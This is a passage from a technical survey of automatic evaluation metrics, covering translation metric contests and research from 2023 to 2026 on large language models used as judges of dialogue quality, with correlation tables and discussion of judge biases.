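*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that metrics based on strong language models had taken the lead at system level. At segment level, the top three metrics were chrF, which measures letter overlap, and BERTScore and YiSi-1, which compare word vectors. None of the three learns from human ratings, yet they ranked above both the language models and the trained metrics that had recently done well.

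Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. Several features of the contest may have contributed. It weighted all 16 language pairs equally, including some, such as English to Maasai and English to Bhojpuri, for which trained metrics had little or no data. The texts were longer and harder than before. Most of the main entries also worked without a reference, while the three leaders all used one.

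The choice of texts may also have contributed. To save effort, raters judged only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This could favor metrics that are sensitive to differences in wording.

The comparison no longer includes any version of BLEURT. BLEU, BERTScore and two versions of COMET were among its nine baselines for 2025.

WMT (2026) put more emphasis on judging translations in context. It also changed its segment-level measure to a Pearson correlation based on differences between pairs of translations, so the rankings aren't directly comparable with those of 2025. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), which presents a low-cost evaluator entered in the contest, describes language-model judges that need no reference as increasingly popular in recent contests. Developers also use such judges. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family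 of translation models, uses a language model with a scoring rubric as its main metric.

The evidence therefore favors language models for choosing between systems. For scoring single segments, no type of metric is reliably best, and the 2025 results show that a trained metric's advantage can disappear when the languages and texts change.

### Why dialogue is harder

Two of these metrics were also tested on small sets of dialogue. SEScore2 effectively tied with BLEURT on 202 utterances written for spoken dialogue systems, with Kendall correlations with ratings of 0.233 and 0.229 respectively. MISMATCH reached a Spearman correlation of 0.40 on replies from PersonaChat, but only after fine-tuning on rated replies from the same collection of just 420 examples. Both metrics need a reference, and Xu and colleagues say they haven't fully explored how SEScore2 handles open-ended text.

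Translation has a source text, which limits the one-to-many problem. If a program deletes half of a translation or substitutes an unrelated sentence, the result is certainly worse, so a designer can safely penalize it heavily. In dialogue, SEScore's rule would count even replacing one good reply with another as a severe error if their meanings differed.

Experts can also list and locate translation errors, such as a wrong number or a missing clause, and the sum of the penalties is a reasonable measure of quality. ABC-Eval uses labels in a similar way to mark contradictions and false statements in conversations. But when a conversation is merely dull, no particular word is wrong, so there is no obvious error for a program to insert.

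MQM ratings come from professional translators who work from a shared list of errors, while most dialogue ratings come from crowd workers who give a general impression. Weak ratings can harm translation metrics too. Juraska and colleagues left WMT's 2021 ratings of translations into English out of MetricX-24's training data because including them made the metric worse. They also dropped most of the 2022 ratings for the same direction, citing the declining quality of work from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which was also the source of the dialogue ratings for ADEM and GRADE.

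## Large language models as judges of conversation, 2023 to 2026

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts by following written instructions. A developer gives the model a conversation, names the qualities to rate and asks for a score, usually from 1 to 5. The model needs no special training for the task.

The main difference between large language model (LLM) judges and earlier metrics such as BLEURT and GRADE is that the earlier metrics required training BERT further on large sets of synthetic examples. LLMs have learned from far more text than BERT and have also been trained to follow instructions, and this broad training supplies much of the coverage that designers once had to add with synthetic examples. It also makes LLM judges easier to adapt. An LLM judge can measure politeness instead of coherence if a user adds a sentence to its instructions, while GRADE,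 which measures only coherence, would need new training data.

### Thirty models on twelve data sets

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 models as judges on six sets of replies and six sets of conversations. Newer models have since replaced all 30, but the study shows what made the early judges effective.

OpenAI's ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) and Google's PaLM 2 rated each text from 1 to 5. They did so five times, and the team averaged the results. The other 28 models followed instructions less reliably, so the team asked them yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply was relevant, and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

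score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, with the rest going to other words, the score is 0.75.

LLaMA-7B, which had only general pre-training, had an average Pearson correlation of 0.16 with the ratings of conversations. Fine-tuning it to follow instructions, which produced Alpaca-7B, raised the correlation to 0.53.

However, many of those ratings came from GPT-4, which the team used to fill gaps in the human data. The study covers 30 combinations of data set and quality for replies and another 30 for conversations. People supplied the ratings for 17 of the reply combinations but only five of the conversation combinations. Many of the open models had been trained on text written by OpenAI's models, so their ratings may match GPT-4's partly because the models resemble it.

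FED is the only set of conversations in the study with human ratings throughout, and it allows language models to be compared with the older trained metrics. The table shows Pearson correlations with people's overall ratings. The figures for GRADE and DynaEval come from Yeh and colleagues. The language models' figures come from Zhang and colleagues for conversations and from *Soda-Eval* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) for replies.

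| Metric or judge | FED replies | FED conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| DynaEval | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The judges did much better than the trained metrics, although nobody had trained them on damaged dialogues for this purpose. But FED's conversations are an easy test. They have also been public since 2020, so the judges' pre-training data may include some of the ratings.

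### Which kinds of damage the judges noticed

Zhang and colleagues also ran stress tests on seven of the models, but not GPT-4. They damaged replies and conversations, then counted how often a model's score fell by more than a set margin. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Damage | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply comes from elsewhere | 62% | 39% | 43% |
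| Reply contradicts the conversation | 53% | 10% | 53% |
| Part of the reply is repeated | 13% | 14% | 2% |
| Utterances in a conversation are shuffled | 44% | 54% | 16% |
| Utterances in a conversation are replaced | 49% | 73% | 8% |
| A speaker contradicts themselves | 37% | 8% | 54% |

ChatGPT had the highest average correlation of the 30 models, but it detected few contradictions despite its broad pre-training. Its weaknesses are harder to explain than those of the older metrics, because its training data is too large and too poorly documented to check for a missing type of example.

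In Khalid and Lee's tests, DialogRPT missed 30 percent of the DailyDialog replies that came from elsewhere. PaLM 2 missed 38 percent, but it was tested on a mixture of two data sets and under a stricter rule, which counted a reply as caught only if the score fell by more than 0.3.

As in some earlier stress tests, a judge whose scores lie close together looks worse than it is. The open model Baize detected almost none of the damage to conversations, yet its average correlation on conversations was 0.49.

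### DSTC11: adding ChatGPT to trained metrics

The 2023 metric track of DSTC11 was one of the first contests in which teams used LLM judges. One task covered English, Chinese and Spanish. The other used English conversations that the organizers had automatically reworded, to test whether metrics' scores still agreed with the original human ratings.

The team that won three of the four rankings combined ChatGPT's ratings with those of several smaller trained networks, including some trained to tell a real next utterance from a wrong one. The team used rated examples to learn how much weight to give each part. The organizers' baseline was much simpler and measured how similar a reply was to the sentence before it and the probability a language model assigned to the reply. The table gives average Spearman correlations from Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues.

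| Test | ChatGPT and trained networks | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, three languages | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Conversations, three languages | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Replies, reworded English | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Conversations, reworded English | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The results for replies are more reliable than those for whole conversations. The conversation test included only three Spanish conversations, and the team and the baseline both scored 0.81 on them. Without Spanish, the team averages 0.62 and the baseline 0.35, a larger lead than the table shows. The baseline did better on reworded conversations, but there were only 59 of them, so each correlation has a standard error of about 0.13.

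The contest also shows that the choice of raters can greatly affect how well they agree. The organizers hired crowd workers for the English ratings, including a group they knew from earlier projects. They report that without this group, agreement between raters was close to random.

### ECoh: incoherent replies written by a language model

GPT-4 was expensive, and only OpenAI could run it, so researchers trained smaller judges. They again used synthetic data, but this time a language model wrote the bad examples.

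In *ECoh*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) had GPT-3.5 write one coherent and one incoherent reply to each of many DailyDialog contexts, with a short explanation for each reply. They wanted the incoherent replies to stay on topic. In one context, a customer asks to exchange a dress that is one size too large. A random wrong reply is "I'd like a book about law." GPT-3.5's wrong reply is "Oh, that's great to hear! I hope it fits perfectly."

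The data set has over 130,000 replies in five languages. The team used it to fine-tune small language models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, to write an explanation and then answer "yes" or "no" to whether a reply is coherent. GPT-4 wrote the replies for the test set. The table gives the F1 score on that test, which is 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes and 0.33 for one that always answers "yes". The last column gives the Pearson correlation with people's relevance ratings of FED replies.

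| Judge | F1 on synthetic replies | Correlation on FED |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on random wrong replies | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| ECoh, 1.8 billion parameters, English data | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| ECoh, 4 billion parameters, all languages | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.51 |

Training on harder wrong replies brought a large gain on synthetic tests but a small one on human ratings, as it had for Gupta and colleagues in 2021. Mendonça and colleagues attribute the small gain to the age of FED's chatbots, which often gave irrelevant replies that a metric trained on random replies can detect.

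The yes-or-no format probably also lowered ECoh's correlations. If human ratings follow a normal distribution, even a perfect judge limited to "yes" or "no" can have a correlation with them of at most 0.80. If 90 percent of replies deserve a "yes", the limit falls to 0.58. GPT-3.5's results on FED also suggest that the format matters. Its correlation with overall ratings was 0.36 when it answered a yes-or-no question about coherence, but 0.58 in the Soda-Eval study, where it rated overall quality from 1 to 5.

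ECoh also had trouble with human conversation. In one FED exchange, a person says they are refactoring code and, when asked what that means, replies, "good question. I don't even know what I am doing". People gave this joke an overall score of 3 out of 4, but ECoh rejected it as a contradiction. All the coherent replies in its training data came from GPT-3.5, which tends to give direct, helpful answers, so the data contained few jokes of this kind.

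### Soda-Eval: new chatbots make different errors

For Soda-Eval, the same three researchers had GPT-4 rate more than 120,000 replies in 10,000 conversations from SODA, a collection written entirely by GPT-3.5. Each conversation started from a statement in a knowledge graph of everyday events, which is related to the graph that ACCENT uses. SODA's graph supplied topics for the conversations but was not used to score the replies.

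Before collecting GPT-4's ratings, Mendonça and colleagues examined 100 of the conversations themselves and compared the errors with those that Finch and colleagues had found in chatbots from before 2022:

| Problem | Older chatbots | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the context | 48% | 0% |
| Lacks common sense | 28% | 12% |
| Contradicts or ignores earlier turns | 15% | 14% |
| Repetitive | 7% | 8% |
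| No problem | 47% | 71% |

This is a clear example of quality drift. The sample no longer contained irrelevant replies, the errors that metrics trained on random negative samples learn to detect, but contradictions were as common as before.

Contradictions are also hard for LLM judges to notice. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) describes a test on newer conversations written by a language model. People considered 12 of the conversations incoherent. GPT-4 called six incoherent, and only two of those were among the 12. The best correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.38, from a set of instructions called LLM-Eval, which had a reported correlation of 0.71 on FED.

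That makes GPT-4 a questionable source of labels, but Soda-Eval's checks were more encouraging. Five people rated 100 replies, and GPT-4's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with their average. The typical rater's correlation with that average was 0.75, which is slightly inflated because the average includes their own rating. The instructions may explain part of the difference between the two studies. For Soda-Eval, GPT-4 judged one reply at a time and had to list the reply's problems before scoring it.

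The five people revised their ratings after seeing GPT-4's list of problems, and the correlation rose to 0.82. They may have deferred to GPT-4, so the increase doesn't show that GPT-4 was right.

The team then fine-tuned small models on GPT-4's ratings. The table shows the models' Spearman correlations before and after fine-tuning, with GPT-4 in the first column and with people in the other two.

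| Model | Soda-Eval (GPT-4's ratings) | FED replies | TopicalChat replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.31 → 0.35 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.23 → 0.49 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.21 → 0.27 |

The models learned to imitate GPT-4 quite well, but this only slightly improved their agreement with human ratings, and Llama 3's agreement fell on FED. Both human-rated datasets contain replies from old chatbots, so they are a poor test of whether the training helps with new ones. The automatic ratings cost about one cent per reply, compared with an estimated 30 cents for a human rater.

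### Self-taught evaluators: answers to the wrong question

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge at Meta without any human ratings or any stronger model's ratings. The judge compares two answers to a request and chooses the better one. The training works as follows:

1. A language model answers a real user's request. This becomes the good answer.
2. The model rewrites the request so that it is closely related but different, and answers the new version as well as it can. This becomes the bad answer to the original request.
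3. The judge compares the two answers 15 times, each time writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The program keeps one comparison with the correct verdict, or drops the example if there is none.
4. The team fine-tunes the judge on the reasoning it has kept, then repeats the process with the improved judge.

For example, if a user asks how to store fresh basil, the bad answer might be good advice on how to dry it, which is fluent, helpful and on topic but answers the wrong question. Earlier methods damaged a good text or picked a wrong one from a collection, while this method produces a bad answer with no other obvious flaw. In step 3, the judge also learns from a line of reasoning as well as from a label, which BLEURT and GRADE did not.

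The team started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and about 20,000 requests that call for reasoning. It tested the judge on three collections of answer pairs:

| Test | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all pairs | 75.4% | 88.3% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat pairs | 58.9% | 84.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| MT-Bench, agreement with people | 77.8% | 78.9% |

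On RewardBench, the self-taught judge beat the same model trained on about 10,000 human-rated examples, which scored 85.6 percent. But its agreement with people on MT-Bench hardly changed. One reason may be that people disagree with each other about which answer is better, which limits how high agreement can go. Another may be that difficult test pairs, like the training pairs, contain many answers that miss the point of the request, while ordinary pairs of chatbot answers differ less clearly.

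The order of the answers also affects such judges' verdicts. Wang and colleagues ran each HelpSteer2 comparison in both orders. The trained judge averaged 71.0 percent accuracy but was right in both orders for only 60.6 percent of pairs. For about a fifth of the pairs, it was right in one order and wrong in the other, a share that training had not reduced.

### DSTC12: small judges and modern chatbots

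In the DSTC12 contest, metrics had to score whole conversations with chatbots from late 2024, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The organizers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters because they wanted to encourage methods that don't depend on prompting the largest commercial models (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*).

Undergraduates chatted with one of six chatbots for about 15 turns, on topics such as finding an apartment, and then filled in a survey. The test set had 120 conversations. The organizers' baseline, Llama 3 8B with simple instructions, beat both teams that took part, one of which had also trained networks on older rated conversations. These are the baseline's Spearman correlations with the students' ratings:

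| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Avoids repetition | 0.39 |
| Overall | 0.38 |
| Relevance | 0.23 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 |
| Talent | 0.10 |
| Capability | 0.07 |
| Empathy | 0.06 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 |
| Skill | −0.10 |
| Trust | −0.11 |

The baseline's official score of 0.17 averages the correlations without their signs, so negative correlations with human ratings also raised a metric's score. The organizers note that some participants may have reversed a scale. With the signs included, the baseline averages 0.12, and the two teams swap ranks, with averages of 0.09 and 0.06. A metric that gave random scores would average about 0.07 by the official method.

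With 120 conversations, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only four of the baseline's ten correlations do. The smaller ones mean little. For example, the judge's instructions describe talent and skill in almost the same words, yet one correlation is positive and the other negative.

The contest excluded the strongest LLM judges, so the low figures don't show that LLM judges in general fail on modern chatbots. The students' ratings are probably noisy as well, since only the student who took part in a conversation rated it. The judges, like human readers, may also have lacked information that only the students had.

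### Audio MultiChallenge: yes-or-no criteria for each reply

Agreement is much higher when a judge checks specific requirements. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI systems handle spoken conversations. The people who recorded the conversations wrote criteria for the system's last reply, such as "Avoids mentioning leather products". An LLM judge read the text of the reply and decided whether it met each criterion.

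The team compared six judges with people on 1,712 of these decisions. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When a judge and a person agree on 90 percent of replies, kappa depends on how many replies each of them passes. If each passes half, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, and kappa is 0.80. If each passes 90 percent, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, and kappa is only 0.44. When both pass the same share, kappa equals the Pearson correlation between their answers, so it can be roughly compared with the other results.

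Kappa ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for OpenAI's o4 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.81. These values are far higher than any correlation in the DSTC12 results.

The judge's results for whole tasks remain somewhat uncertain, because a system passes a task only if its reply meets all of about four criteria. Gosai and colleagues report 93 percent agreement on single decisions. If disagreements were independent, the judge and a person would disagree on at least one criterion in about a quarter of the tasks. Not all of these disagreements would change the result, since the reply may fail another criterion anyway.

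The criteria also move much of the work from the judge to people, who have to decide in advance what a good reply must contain. They can do this for a fixed test, but not for every conversation a chatbot may have.

### Judges that favor certain systems

A judge may prefer its own text or a related model's. Researchers usually try to avoid this self-preference instead of measuring it. Gosai and colleagues did not use the systems they were testing as judges. For ECoh, Mendonça and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the other models' explanations but not its own.

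These precautions can't remove a preference that many models share. In DSTC12, all the automatic metrics rated the Mistral chatbot higher than people did, relative to the other chatbots. None of the entries that the organizers describe used a Mistral model as a judge. The baseline judge was a small Llama 3, so if it had simply preferred its own model family, it would have favored the larger Llama 3 among the chatbots. The organizers call the finding strange and think it probably explains why the metrics did much worse on the test set than on the development set.

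One possible cause is that the judges favored a certain style of reply. In the Soda-Eval paper, Mendonça and colleagues note that language models tend to favor helpful and wordy replies, and that GPT-4 flagged problems in some short replies that people might accept. If Mistral's replies were longer than the others, that could explain its high scores, but the contest report doesn't compare lengths. Using several judges from different companies would not help if they all favored the same style.

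### Does the kind of question explain the differences?

The contrast between Audio MultiChallenge and DSTC12 suggests that LLM judges agree with people about checkable facts and disagree about impressions, but other differences between the studies could also explain it. Audio MultiChallenge used much stronger judges on single replies, with human graders who followed the same written criteria. DSTC12 used a small model on whole conversations, with students who answered a survey in their own way.

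Results from a single judge on a single set of conversations are a better test of the rule, and they support it only in part. On FED, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 for coherence, 0.74 for overall quality, 0.69 for how engaging the conversation was, and 0.53 for diversity. Diversity had the lowest correlation, although it should be one of the easier qualities to check because varied replies differ visibly from one another. In DSTC12, repetition, trust and empathy fit the rule. Overall quality does not, because it is the vaguest question and had nearly the highest correlation.

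How well LLM judges do depends at least as much on the conversations they rate as on the question they are asked. They did well on coherence in FED, whose conversations come from a mixture of people and old chatbots. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* reports a best correlation for coherence of 0.27 on newer conversations written by a language model. The question was nearly the same, but few of these conversations were incoherent, and their errors were less obvious.

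A judge's assessment also depends on how much of the conversation it considers. One of the GPT-4o judges that Shil and Samui compared with SKG-Eval was instructed to consider only the user's latest message and the reply, so it could not detect contradictions with earlier turns.

Most of these figures also come from judges that newer models have replaced. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and even GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 date from 2025. Judges have probably improved since, as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests. But the chatbots they rate have also improved, and the chatbots' remaining errors are harder to find, so agreement between judges and people may not have risen.

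To isolate the effect of the question, researchers would have to ask one current judge about both task completion and conversation quality in the same conversations, then compare both sets of answers with people's. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses a design suited to this. Nine AI systems hold conversations with a simulated user who makes three requests, such as asking when a game takes place. An LLM judge decides whether the system fully met each request, and separately rates the conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. The two methods can rank the nine systems very differently, even though correctness has the largest weight in the quality rating. Evidence that a judge agrees with people about task completion is therefore not evidence that it agrees with them about conversation quality.
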